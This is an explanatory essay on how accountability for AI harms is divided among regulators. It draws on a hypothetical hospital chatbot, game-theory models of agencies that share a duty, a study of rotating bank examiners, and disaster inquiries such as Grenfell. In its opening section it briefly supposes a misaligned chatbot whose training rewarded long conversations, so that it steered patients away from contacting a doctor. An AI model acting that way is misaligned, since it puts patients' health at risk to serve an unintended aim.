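# Accountability for AI harms when many agencies share responsibility

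## What accountability is and how agencies come to share it

Governments oversee artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through bodies set up for other purposes, such as medicines regulators, data protection offices and financial supervisors. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counted 144 public bodies that govern general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, in the European Union and nineteen countries other than the United States and China. Nine of these bodies were dedicated AI regulators. One AI system can therefore fall under several agencies at once, or under none. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether a single AI law would make it clearer who must answer when a system causes harm.

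In a hypothetical case, a hospital in England puts a chatbot on its website for discharged patients. A man who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks what he can use for a sore knee. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin. Two days later, an ambulance brings him back to the hospital with a stomach haemorrhage.

The company that built the chatbot is its developer (EU law says "provider"), and the hospital that put it to use is the deployer. If the chatbot had the intended aim of giving sound advice but got drug interactions wrong too often, it would be an unreliable system. If training had instead rewarded it for long conversations, so that it steered patients away from calling a doctor, it would be a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues an aim its developer or user did not intend. The injury is the same in both cases, but an investigator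 would need error rates to show that the chatbot was unreliable and some account of what its training rewarded to show that it was misaligned.

Four regulators share responsibility for the matter. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees software that counts as a medical device. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law but does not judge whether a system is clinically safe. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects hospitals and other providers, not products. *AI in UK Healthcare*, a guide by the National Health Service support unit Midlands and Lancashire CSU, describes these three remits. The Competition and Markets Authority enforces consumer law, which binds digital health companies that contract with patients, according to Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2025* (2025). It would therefore have an interest if the developer also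 sold the chatbot directly to the public.

The law gives each of these agencies a mandate, which sets out its subjects, powers and duties. If the chatbot counts as a medical device, the mandates of the MHRA and the CQC overlap, because the man's injury involves both a product the MHRA regulates and a hospital the CQC regulates. If it does not, the MHRA has no role and none of the remaining agencies is responsible for the product itself. This leaves a gap, which is a harm that falls within no agency's mandate or within the mandate of an agency that lacks the power to act.

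Some AI tools may have no clear regulator. The UK government acknowledges that not all healthcare AI tools qualify as medical devices, and the charity Patient Safety Learning has listed who regulates the rest as an unresolved question. In the United States, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compared federal AI documents with expert judgements of which sectors are most exposed. The documents tended to leave gaps where harms were complex, indirect or cumulative, or where no one was clearly responsible to begin with.

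### What it takes to hold someone to account

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An accountability forum is the body to which the actor owes this account, such as a court, parliament, regulator or inquiry.

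This excludes much of what is called accountability. If the hospital publishes the chatbot's error rate on its website, that is transparency, which Bovens treated as only a precondition for accountability, because no particular forum has to scrutinise the figures. Consulting patients before the launch does not count either, because accountability concerns past conduct and there is none yet to judge. Consequences need only be possible, and they can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still report to a parliament that can put pressure on a minister.

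AI researchers also use this definition. *LAAF* (2026), a review of research on accountability for applications built on large language models, found that most studies that define accountability define it as this relation between an actor and a forum.

A regulator can be both a forum and an actor. The CQC is a forum when it questions the hospital and an actor when a parliamentary committee questions the CQC. The hospital has what Bovens called the problem of many eyes, because several forums want different information from it and judge it by different criteria. The committee has the reverse problem. It can see that the man came to harm, but each of the four agencies in front of it has only a partial explanation.

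Dennis Thompson (1980) named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everybody collectively, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official's acts or omissions helped cause the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused the official.

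Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, also argued against the excuse, common in large organisations, that "if I don't do it, someone else will". If one person can use this excuse, so can everyone else, and then nobody is responsible. Regulators have a similar excuse. The CQC may assume that the MHRA cleared the chatbot, while the MHRA assumes that the CQC would notice an unsafe one on inspection.

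The philosophers Braham and van Hees split Thompson's problem into responsibility voids, where no one is responsible for the outcome, and fragmented responsibility, where the people involved are responsible for different features of it. The hospital case looks more like fragmentation. The ICO could answer for the patient's data and the CQC for the hospital's procedures, and a forum could receive satisfactory accounts from both but hear nothing about the haemorrhage. This is accountability diffusion, in which a duty is spread over so many bodies that none can be made to answer for the outcome. One remedy is a lead agency, a single body that the law names in advance as answerable for the shared task.

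### Preventing harm and answering for it

A health service can ask many organisations to prevent harm and still keep one of them answerable when prevention fails. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the duties attached to a role, which concern future conduct, from liability and moral accountability, which concern harm already done. Having a duty does not by itself make someone liable, and the paper warns that blame tends to fall on the person nearest the machine. In the hospital, that might be a nurse whose job included glancing over the chatbot's transcripts. The chatbot itself cannot be held legally responsible, because AI has no legal personality. According to *AI in healthcare*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group under the senior judge known as the Master of the Rolls, has confirmed this for England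 and Wales.

British debate about medical AI shows how easily people confuse the two duties. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the MHRA collected 761 responses on how to regulate AI in healthcare. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) records a strong consensus that accountability should not rest with a single person or institution. But respondents disagreed about who should be liable when AI contributes to harm. Some chose the clinician, some the hospital, and others the manufacturer.

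HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that in September 2026 the commission advising the MHRA recommended a "shared-responsibility model", with distinct duties for manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators. England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, welcomed it. Its interim chief executive wrote in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) that managing the safety implications of AI "is not the responsibility of any one organisation". This is hard to dispute as a description of prevention, and the same statement praised the commission for wanting clear lines of accountability. But after the event, any of the four agencies could use the same sentence as an excuse to the man's family.

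Responsibility spreads among companies as well as public bodies, and the remedies differ. There may be a whole supply chain of firms behind the chatbot, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) discusses how little each firm can see beyond its own contractual partners. Contracts and courts can help with this. The commission wants contracts between manufacturers and hospitals to set out which risk controls each side has promised. The man's solicitor could use a well-drafted contract to identify which organisation to pursue, but not which regulator should have stopped the chatbot before he used it.

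When several kinds of company share responsibility for an AI system, several agencies may share it too, because each kind of company can bring in another agency. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) describes data collectors, AI firms and hospital staff who work under different regulators, with no central control and with information lost at each handover.

### One statute and one regulator

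Having one law on AI is different from having one regulator, though people who call for "one law" often have a single regulator in mind. An omnibus statute is one law that sets rules for AI across all or most sectors. A sectoral regime leaves oversight to the bodies and laws that already govern each field, such as medicine, finance or road safety. Either can have one enforcer or many. The table includes two examples from outside AI law because they show the single-enforcer arrangements more clearly.

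| | One enforcer | Many enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| One statute | UK General Data Protection Regulation: the ICO enforces it | EU AI Act: national authorities and the European Commission's AI Office enforce it |
| Many statutes | Australia's competition, consumer and some sector-specific rules: one commission enforces them | UK oversight of AI: each regulator applies its own laws in its own field |

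The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *UK AI regulation all eyes no hands* contrasts the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission with Britain's practice of setting up separate regulators for communications, water and energy. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* covers at least ten British bodies that deal with AI, including the Gambling Commission and the Civil Aviation Authority.

If the man's hospital were in Lyon, a single law covering many sectors, the EU AI Act, would apply, but he would still face several authorities. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products already on sale, also check many AI systems under the Act. The AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which may include the model behind the chatbot. His haemorrhage might count as a "serious incident", which the Act requires to be reported to an authority.

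A general statute does not guarantee that anyone receives reports of serious incidents, either. South Korea's act places binding duties on companies that build large models, but Schwab and colleagues found that neither the act nor its enforcement decree created a channel for reporting serious incidents. The only reporting provision they found was in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, which would not help a hospital patient. A draft notice that might close part of this gap was out for consultation in mid-2026.

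### Two opposed claims

Supporters of an omnibus statute claim that it makes responsibility clearer. Their best argument is that sectoral regimes leave gaps, because lawmakers wrote those regimes' triggers for other kinds of harm. Schwab and colleagues point out that when an authority uses an existing reporting channel for AI incidents, even a severe incident may trigger no duty to report if it involves no personal data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction. The haemorrhage could be such an incident, because the hospital handled the man's data lawfully and the website never went down. An AI statute could cover the chatbot whatever its purpose.

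Even the UK government, which chose a sector-by-sector approach in its 2023 white paper on AI regulation, conceded that some AI risks arise across regulators' remits or in the gaps between them. One of its examples was an automated triage system that gives wrong medical advice and leaves liability unclear.

The opposing claim is that an omnibus statute makes responsibility less clear, because it seldom replaces the older laws it is added to. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an EU bank that uses AI to score borrowers. The bank is a data controller under data protection law and a deployer under the AI Act, and it is also subject to national financial regulation and to rules on investment services, consumer credit and equality. One finding of bias could put a firm in breach of several regimes. Each may have its own enforcer, and each enforcer has some reason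 to wait for another to act first.

The white paper made a related objection, that a new cross-sector AI regulator would bring "complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with the work of existing experts. This objection applies to a new regulator but not to a statute that existing regulators would enforce, although such a statute wouldn't give the man one office to write to either.

Opponents can also point to the powers that older agencies already hold. Financial firms tend to follow their supervisor's guidance even where it creates no statutory duty, because the supervisor already has them on its register and will raise the matter at the next meeting. Most new AI bodies lack this leverage. Of the 31 that Schwab and colleagues identified as created specifically for AI, four had enforcement powers, and one of those existed only in a Kenyan bill. But the enforceable sectoral provisions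 in their data applied to systems already running inside supervised organisations, and none covered a developer's underlying model.

Both claims can be right about the same law, because a law may close one gap and create an overlap. The dispute is then about whether gaps or overlaps do more damage in practice, and whether naming a lead agency can prevent most of the damage from overlaps.

### Four tests

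To compare the claims against real events, one can put the same questions to each case:

1. Naming: could an affected person have named the responsible body beforehand?
2. Power: did that body have both the duty and the power to act?
3. Timing: did it act in time?
4. Consequences: was anyone made to answer if it did not?

Anyone can apply the naming and power tests to the text of a law before a harm occurs. The other two tests work only after a failure has occurred, and public failures are a skewed sample because harms that agencies quietly prevent rarely leave a record.

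If the man's daughter had tried to find out who would be responsible for any bad advice the chatbot gave, the answer would pass the naming test only if it named one regulator rather than listing all four, however accurate the list. That regulator could still call on the other three for help.

Making an agency responsible for AI harms does little if the agency lacks the power to act. Of the 144 bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped, 48 percent had enforcement powers, 14 percent had constrained powers, and 37 percent had none. Critics quoted by Gilbert + Tobin described the British government's approach as "all eyes, no hands" because it had equipped itself to watch for AI risks but not to prevent them.

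Timing is harder to judge because the law seldom sets a deadline. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some duty to report serious incidents, and only six stated a fixed period. In most cases, it is fair to judge an agency's timing by what it knew and when. If the CQC had received three complaints about the chatbot a month before the man used it, silence would be a failure regardless of any statutory deadline.

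The consequences test applies to agencies as well as companies, and an explanation alone does not satisfy it. Thompson criticised the American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 because it published a detailed account of what government agencies had done but deliberately declined to blame any individual. In Bovens's terms, the commission obtained the explanation but withheld part of the judgement. Similarly, a fine on the chatbot's developer would only partly meet the test if a regulator had ignored warnings and never had to explain why.

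## Why agencies with shared duties may do too little or too much

Shared mandates are common, at least in the United States. The average federal law delegates power to almost three executive agencies, according to figures from the political scientists Farhang and Yaver cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*. It also has about two and a half clauses that give more than one body authority over the same activity.

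Freeman and Rossi's *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) distinguishes overlapping delegations, which give several agencies the same or similar functions, from fragmented ones, which make each agency responsible for part of a larger whole. It opens with President Obama's joke about fragmentation, in which the Interior Department is in charge of salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department in salt water. Some laws also contain concurrence requirements, which make an agency get another's agreement before it can act. Freeman and Rossi avoid the word "redundancy" for these arrangements because it suggests that the agencies literally duplicate each other. Britain's medicines regulator and its hospital inspectorate, for instance, don't duplicate each other even when the same chatbot concerns them both.

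In 2006, the legal scholar Jacob Gersen wrote about overlapping jurisdiction and about gaps between agencies' jurisdictions, which he called underlapping jurisdiction. He examined why a legislature might create overlaps on purpose. For example, two agencies responsible for the same subject may compete to handle it well, and the legislature can compare what they report.

A harm can also go unaddressed when several agencies have the power to deal with it. William Buzbee, another legal scholar, called this a "regulatory commons" in 2003, by analogy with a shared pasture that every farmer uses and none looks after. A regulator in a commons is unlikely to be blamed for the status quo. It cannot control the other regulators, and their decisions may make its rules ineffective. Officials who want credit for solving a problem will tend to choose a different one. If Buzbee is right, an AI statute that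 gave four more agencies power over hospital chatbots could close a legal gap without making patients safer.

### What a second agency adds

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that overlap, which reformers of public administration often treat as waste, can be a safety feature, because an organisation with duplicate parts can be more reliable than any one of them. Car makers fit two braking circuits for the same reason.

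Suppose three agencies monitor for dangerous chatbots and each misses 30% of them. If the misses are independent, meaning that one agency's miss doesn't make the others more likely to miss, the chance that all three miss the same chatbot is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. A single agency would have to cut its miss rate to about one-eleventh of its current level to do as well.

The calculation applies only where each agency looks for the same danger and can stop it alone. In the hospital case, the data protection regulator does not judge clinical safety, so its involvement does not protect patients from bad advice about ibuprofen. When agencies must concur, adding more of them lowers the chance of stopping a danger. If all three agencies had to spot the danger and agree before any of them could act, they would stop 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 of dangerous chatbots, or about 34%.

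Sharing a duty may also make each agency less careful. But three agencies together would miss more dangers than a single agency that misses 30% only if each missed more than about 67%, over double the single agency's rate, since 0.67 cubed is about 0.3. With two agencies, the limit is about 55%.

Relying on the same information is harder to make up for. If all three agencies learn about chatbots from the developer's own report, and that report is missing 10% of the time, all three fail in those cases. In the other 90% of cases, all three still fail 2.7% of the time. The overall miss rate is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.027), or about 12%. A lone agency using the same report would miss 37%, so three are still better than one, but adding more agencies that rely on that report can't bring the rate below 10%. A second, independent channel, such as reports from ambulance crews, would cut the three agencies'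 miss rate to under 4%, even if that channel also failed 10% of the time.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American experts wanted more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) raised three problems with this idea. First, an extra guard might be a thief's accomplice and disable the others' defences. Engineers call a failure that defeats every backup at once a common-mode error. Second, guards might shirk because they count on one another. Third, managers who feel well protected might overcompensate by taking more risks, as a hospital would if it tested a chatbot less thoroughly because two regulators were watching.

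Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. Two people who replied to Sagan disagreed about how widely his argument applies. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought redundancy in this sense had little relevance to nuclear security and preferred to start by assessing the risks. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another's performance in ways that technical components do not, and extended the point to almost any decision about how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. Agencies might well behave like guards, but none of these papers tested this.

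### Why every agency may wait

Landau's arithmetic assumes that an agency responds automatically to any danger it notices. But the agency has to decide whether to act, and acting takes staff time and may bring a lawsuit from the company. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analysed a game that models this decision and connected it with "diffusion of responsibility", the psychologists' term for bystanders' tendency to expect someone else to respond to an emergency.

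In the game, each of n agencies chooses whether to act without knowing what the others will do. If at least one acts, every agency receives a benefit b. Each agency that acts gives up c, which is less than b. If no agency acts, none receives anything.

An agency that acts gets b − c for certain. Let q be the chance that any given agency waits. An agency that waits gets b unless the other n − 1 agencies all wait too, so it can expect b × (1 − q^(n−1)). If everyone else were sure to act, it would rather wait, and if everyone else were sure to wait, it would rather act. When all the agencies behave alike, the only stable outcome is therefore one in which each is indifferent between the two. Setting the two gains equal gives:

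q^(n−1) = c/b

The chance that all n agencies wait is q^n, which works out as:

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

The table shows the results when acting costs a quarter of the benefit, so that c/b = 0.25.

| Agencies | Chance that a given agency acts | Chance that nobody acts | Chance that two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | none |
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 56% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% | 46% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% | 43% |

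A sole agency always acts, because the benefit exceeds the cost. As more agencies share the duty, the chance that nobody acts rises towards 25%. Agencies can also duplicate work in the same game. With two agencies, both act more than half the time, although one would have been enough. Each agency's expected gain is b − c however many others there are, the same as if it always acted.

The two calculations can be combined. Suppose three agencies each miss 30% of dangers, and an alert from any one of them reaches the other two. All three agencies miss the same danger only 2.7% of the time. When they know of a danger, the formula gives a 12.5% chance that all three wait. In total, they fail to act on about 15% of dangers, half the rate of a lone agency. But if newspapers have already reported the danger, no agency has to detect it, so a lone agency always acts, while the three still fail 12.5%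 of the time. With these numbers, sharing helps only if a lone agency would miss more than about 13% of dangers. So the case for overlap is stronger for harms that are hard to spot than for harms that everyone already knows about.

Several of the game's assumptions don't hold for real agencies. Agencies can talk to each other, and one can wait to see what another does. Their costs also differ. A medicines regulator that already employs people to assess software can act more cheaply than a competition authority that would have to hire them. And when each agency's mandate covers only part of a problem, action by one agency may not be enough.

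Communication matters because the game has other stable outcomes, in which one agency always acts and the rest always wait. Agencies that talk may settle on one of these themselves, and a law that names a lead agency is meant to produce the same result. Talking could also make things worse if each agency takes the others' interest in the case as a sign that another agency is handling it.

The assumption that every agency benefits equally, whoever acts, is also doubtful, because an agency that acts may win public credit. If that credit is worth r, the cost in the formula falls from c to c − r. With five agencies and credit worth a fifth of the benefit, the chance that nobody acts drops from 18% to about 2%, and on average between two and three agencies act. If the credit exceeds the cost, all five act. Under the same law, agencies may therefore neglect an obscure harm while too many of them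 respond to a famous one.

In experiments, people in larger groups do volunteer less often, as the game predicts, but the chance that nobody volunteers has not risen with group size as predicted. *Let George Do It*, which sets out the same prediction, acknowledges that many large groups have overcome free-riding. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) changes the game so that the cost of volunteering falls steeply as more players join in. If that cost is low enough, a larger group can be more likely to succeed. Agencies that share investigators might fit this version better than Diekmann's. The percentages in the table are best read as an illustration of how incentives weaken, not as forecasts of how often regulators will fail.

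A legislature can also choose how many agencies to have. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) modelled a political principal, such as a parliament, that decides how many agents should handle a task. The agents choose their own policies or levels of effort, and may want something different from the principal. Extra agents can help a principal whose agents disagree with it. But if even one agent has similar aims to the principal, extra agents help less, and the group may do worse than that agent alone because each leaves work to the others. In Ting's model, overlap therefore helps protect a government against an unwilling regulator, but may be unnecessary if the government trusts its regulator.

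Foarta (2022) gives a different defence of overlap in *How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability*. Having several agencies of differing capacity carry out the same policy may look inefficient, but it can help voters hold politicians to account. This kind of accountability concerns a government's record as a whole, and would not help an injured patient find out which agency should have acted.

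### Bank examiners who take turns

Evidence on how real agencies share a duty is scarce, because companies often choose their own regulator and a lenient regulator may simply attract weaker companies. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues avoided this problem in a study of American banking, *Inconsistent Regulators* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2014).

Banks chartered by a state answer to that state's banking department and to a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns inspecting many of these banks, at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and use the same rating scale, from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest. Because the schedule is fixed, federal examiners should not systematically arrive when a bank is in worse shape, so Agarwal and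 colleagues could compare state and federal examiners at the same bank. Their main sample contained about 45,000 examinations of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. Only banks that had started with a rating of 1 or 2 were in the rotation.

Federal examiners were tougher than state examiners, rating the same bank 0.095 points worse on average, about a third of the typical variation in a bank's rating over time. They issued 62% of the 5,946 downgrades, while state examiners issued 55% of the 2,951 upgrades. The paper describes federal examiners as about twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank. The raw counts give a ratio of 1.6 overall and 2.7 for banks that the Federal Reserve examined. Ratings tended to worsen after a federal visit and partly recover after a state one.

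During federal turns, banks also reported more bad loans, held slightly more capital and made lower profits, but their lending grew at about the same rate. Agarwal and colleagues took this to mean that federal examiners were making banks acknowledge problems. Some banks began adjusting their books up to two quarters before the federal examiners were due.

When two examiners give different ratings, the difference doesn't show which of them is right. In a letter about an earlier draft of the study, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012), which represents the state regulators, rejected the presumption that a harsher rating must be correct. It argued that examiners have to use judgement and that state officials know local conditions. It called the relationship between the two sides a "productive tension" and objected that the study could not treat their ratings as separate decisions,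 because they coordinate closely, share information and often both take part in an examination.

Coordination would make the two sets of ratings more alike, so it cannot easily explain why they differ. The point about harshness is harder to answer. The 2013 version of the paper reported that the gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed. At individual banks, a one-standard-deviation increase in the past gap was associated with a 40% higher likelihood of severe distress later. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that treating these patterns as causal would require further assumptions.

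State examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high. A one-standard-deviation rise in unemployment widened the gap with federal examiners by around 50%. States that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, tended to be closer to the federal standard. Measures of corruption, including how often examiners moved to jobs in finance, did not explain the difference. State examiners apparently had a reason to protect local jobs that federal examiners lacked, and some had fewer resources.

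Before rotation began, many of these banks faced both examiners in every cycle. Agarwal and colleagues compared them with similar national banks and savings institutions whose supervision had not changed. Once the examiners began taking turns, the state-chartered banks' ratings improved by about 0.08 points relative to the comparison group, and the banks reported fewer bad loans. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of weaker supervision because they assumed that the stricter examiner's view had prevailed when both took part.

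In the dispute over AI laws, the study is evidence against the idea that one set of rules is enough to produce one standard. An omnibus statute with many enforcers could also be applied inconsistently, especially if some of them care more than others about local employers. The study gives less support to having a single regulator. If Congress had left these banks to state examiners alone, supervision would probably have been even more lenient, and there would have been no federal ratings to reveal it. Supervision weakened when two checks in each cycle became one, which supports Landau's argument.

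### Duplicated and conflicting demands

Congress introduced the rotation so that banks would not face both a federal and a state examination in the same year. Banks' expenses fell relative to income after the change, so supervision became cheaper as well as more lenient.

Duplication costs companies money in other fields too. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues found that contractors' compliance costs in public-private partnerships in China rose with bureaucratic redundancy, though not linearly. Such costs are easier to justify when the extra agency checks something new. When the same hospital employee uses the same files to answer a second questionnaire about a chatbot, the hospital does more work but patients gain hardly any protection.

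Conflicting demands are worse than repeated ones, because a company cannot meet them all by working harder. A data protection regulator might press the hospital to delete patients' conversations with the chatbot promptly, while a medical device regulator might want them kept in case of an investigation. Freeman and Rossi warn that agencies working against each other can waste the expertise that justified having several of them. Freeman and Rossi favour coordinating agencies, for example through consultation duties and formal agreements, over merging them.

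A merger would not end the difficulty, because an agency that takes on several goals may neglect one of them. Biber (2012), responding to Freeman and Rossi, describes a lasting choice between lumping decisions together and splitting them up. Conflicts between separate agencies at least tend to become visible, but they also give the hospital a defence. If it deleted the conversations and a patient was later harmed, it could tell the device regulator that it had only done what the data regulator asked.

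## What disaster inquiries found when responsibility was divided

A warning prevents harm only if it gets from someone who knows about a danger to someone who can stop it, and if it is somebody's job to make that happen. When several bodies share responsibility, the knowledge, power and duty may be split between them. In the hospital case, an ambulance crew might be the first to notice that patients were bleeding after taking the chatbot's advice. The medicines regulator might have the power to take the chatbot off the market, and the hospital inspectorate the duty to check how the hospital was using it. Unless someone has to coordinate the three, each can do its own job properly while the chatbot stays online.

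A warning can be lost at each handover. If it needs three handovers and each works nine times in ten, it arrives only 73% of the time. Nobody notices the loss, because the sender believes someone is dealing with the problem and the intended recipient doesn't know there was a warning. Public inquiries can reconstruct how the warning was lost, since many have the power to demand documents and testimony from every organization involved.

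### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. During a recent refurbishment, builders had covered the concrete tower with panels of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between thin aluminium sheets. Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan (2024), the panel that ran the second phase of the public inquiry, blamed central government and the construction industry for failing for decades to act on what they knew about combustible walls.

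Several bodies shared responsibility for keeping such panels off tall buildings. The most important chance to do so came from a series of fire tests in 2001 and 2002.

| Body | Function | Response to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory | Tested cladding and investigated fires for the government | Reported the results without a clear warning |
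| The government department for building (its name changed several times) | Wrote the building regulations and the guidance on meeting them | Published nothing and left the guidance as it was |
| Trading standards officers | Enforced the law on false claims about products | Never heard about the results |
| Councils and private inspectors | Checked individual building projects | Went on using the same guidance |

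The guidance accepted panels on tall buildings if they met a standard called Class 0. Class 0 mainly concerned how flames spread across a surface, so a panel with a metal face could pass even if its core burned easily. In 1994, the BRE scientist Raymond Connolly set fire to ten full-scale cladding systems and concluded that the small laboratory tests behind Class 0 did not adequately measure the hazard on their own, but the department kept the standard.

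After a fatal fire in 1999 at Garnock Court, a block of flats in Scotland, BRE tested the panels for the local council and found they did not meet even Class 0. BRE left this out of its report to the department on the same fire. Moore-Bick and colleagues thought the omission was probably deliberate but could not establish who was responsible or why. Brian Martin, who had co-written one of the reports to the council, was then on part-time secondment to the department. He told the inquiry he had not discussed the finding with the official he reported to there.

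A parliamentary committee looked into cladding after the same fire and recommended in December 1999 that all cladding should either be non-combustible or be shown to be safe in a full-scale test. The officials' note to the minister omitted this view and described none of the committee's recommendations as substantial. The minister, Nick Raynsford, had given evidence to the committee and told the inquiry he was confident he had read the committee's report. But Moore-Bick and colleagues found that the note did not give him enough information to question his officials' reasoning or choose a different course.

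In 2001, BRE tested a wall clad in aluminium panels with polyethylene cores. The wall exceeded the external temperature limits within three minutes. After five minutes the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the test rig, and staff stopped the test before six minutes. The panel had nevertheless achieved Class 0. BRE also ran the small laboratory tests on eleven products sold as Class 0, and only four met the standard.

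Sarah Colwell, who led the project at BRE, was shocked by the speed of the fire. She and her colleague Deborah Smith both thought that such panels were unsuitable for high-rise buildings. But BRE's report of September 2002 said only that the panel had been among the worst performers in some of the tests and that this might need further consideration. BRE's scientists thought they should present the evidence and leave the department to interpret it. Anthony Burd, the responsible official, apparently expected BRE to explain what the results meant. According to the BBC's *Grenfell Tower*, Colwell told the inquiry that BRE had passed the results to the government to "alert and identify" the problem.

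Neither BRE nor the department told the manufacturers or trading standards officers about the seven products that had failed, and nobody told ministers. The department had also overlooked an industry survey reply in which the engineering firm WS Atkins described rapid fire spread in aluminium panels with combustible cores. Nobody published the test results until after the inquiry had begun. Moore-Bick and colleagues concluded that the department had shelved the results and then forgotten them. They found no evidence of a deliberate decision to ignore a known danger.

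Grenfell is weaker evidence against divided responsibility than it first appears. Division helps explain why BRE's alarm did not reach the department in plain words. But from September 2002 the department had a report linking a Class 0 panel to very poor fire performance, and it also wrote the guidance that accepted Class 0. By then the department largely had the knowledge, power and duty to act, and a single regulator could have set aside the same report. Moore-Bick and colleagues also found that by 2016 the department was well aware of the risks of combustible cladding and still failed to act.

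### The single construction regulator

The inquiry nevertheless concluded that regulation of the construction industry had become too complex and fragmented. According to the lawyer Jessica Tresham's summary, its evidence showed that no regulatory body had a "big picture view", so no one connected the risks. The inquiry's first recommendation was a single regulator whose duties would include regulating and certifying construction products, overseeing building control and licensing the main contractors on high-risk buildings. It also recommended that one minister take over fire safety functions that three ministries shared.

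The UK government accepted the single regulator in principle in February 2025, according to its *Annual Report February 2026* (2026). But it refused to transfer two functions to the regulator, testing and certifying construction products and issuing certificates of compliance, because they would create a new conflict of interest. If the regulator had certified a panel that later burned, for example, it would have to investigate its own decision. Private certifiers have a conflict of interest too, because manufacturers pay them. The government has proposed to license and supervise these firms and to give the regulator power to demand test data.

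Nine years after the fire, the single regulator does not yet exist. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) lists the recommendation as in progress. In January 2026, ministers turned the Building Safety Regulator, which had been part of the Health and Safety Executive, into a separate body, and its staff moved across in June. The single regulator will be built from this body, but Parliament has to pass a law first. The government counts the recommendation to move fire safety from the Home Office to the housing ministry as complete.

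The government also promised to consult on how to improve investigations of serious building incidents, perhaps through a standalone organisation. So a reform intended to reduce fragmentation would keep certification separate and might add a new body. This is reasonable if each separate body provides an independent check. The 2001 test results would have been harder to forget if an outside investigator had been entitled to see and publish them.

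### Three other failures

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) lost track of two of the future hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, according to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. In January 2000, the CIA was following Mihdhar as a suspected member of al-Qaeda and knew that he had a US visa. By March, it also knew that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not put either man on the government's watchlist, and the commission found that the information had not reached the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which could have looked for them inside the country.

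An FBI analyst seconded to the CIA put the information together in August 2001, and both men then went onto the watchlist. The FBI treated the search as routine and gave it to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. Another FBI analyst misunderstood the rules separating intelligence from criminal work and kept experienced criminal investigators out of the search. The two men boarded the plane that hit the Pentagon. The commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests for a patient without an attending physician to coordinate them. It recommended a national intelligence director and a joint counterterrorism centre, but did not propose merging the CIA and the FBI.

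Before Covid-19, Britain's "lead government department" model put the health department in charge of pandemics, so the arrangement would have met a requirement to name a lead agency. The general danger was also well known. SARS, a coronavirus disease, had killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003, and a related virus had spread through South Korean healthcare facilities in 2015. But British planners concentrated on influenza.

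*Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, found inadequate focus on a testing, tracing and isolation system that the government could expand quickly. Several organisations were doing the same work, but there were gaps that neither ministers nor officials had noticed. Responsibilities were also too far removed from ministers and senior officials for them to oversee the work effectively. General knowledge of the danger did not lead to a decision to prepare for this form of it.

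Naming a health department as the lead did not give it enough power, because it could not direct schools, borders and the economy. The former minister Michael Gove told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that "too much was asked" of the department early on, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. The inquiry recommended abolishing the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole of society. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the government, would lead instead. It would still be a lead agency, but with more influence over other departments.

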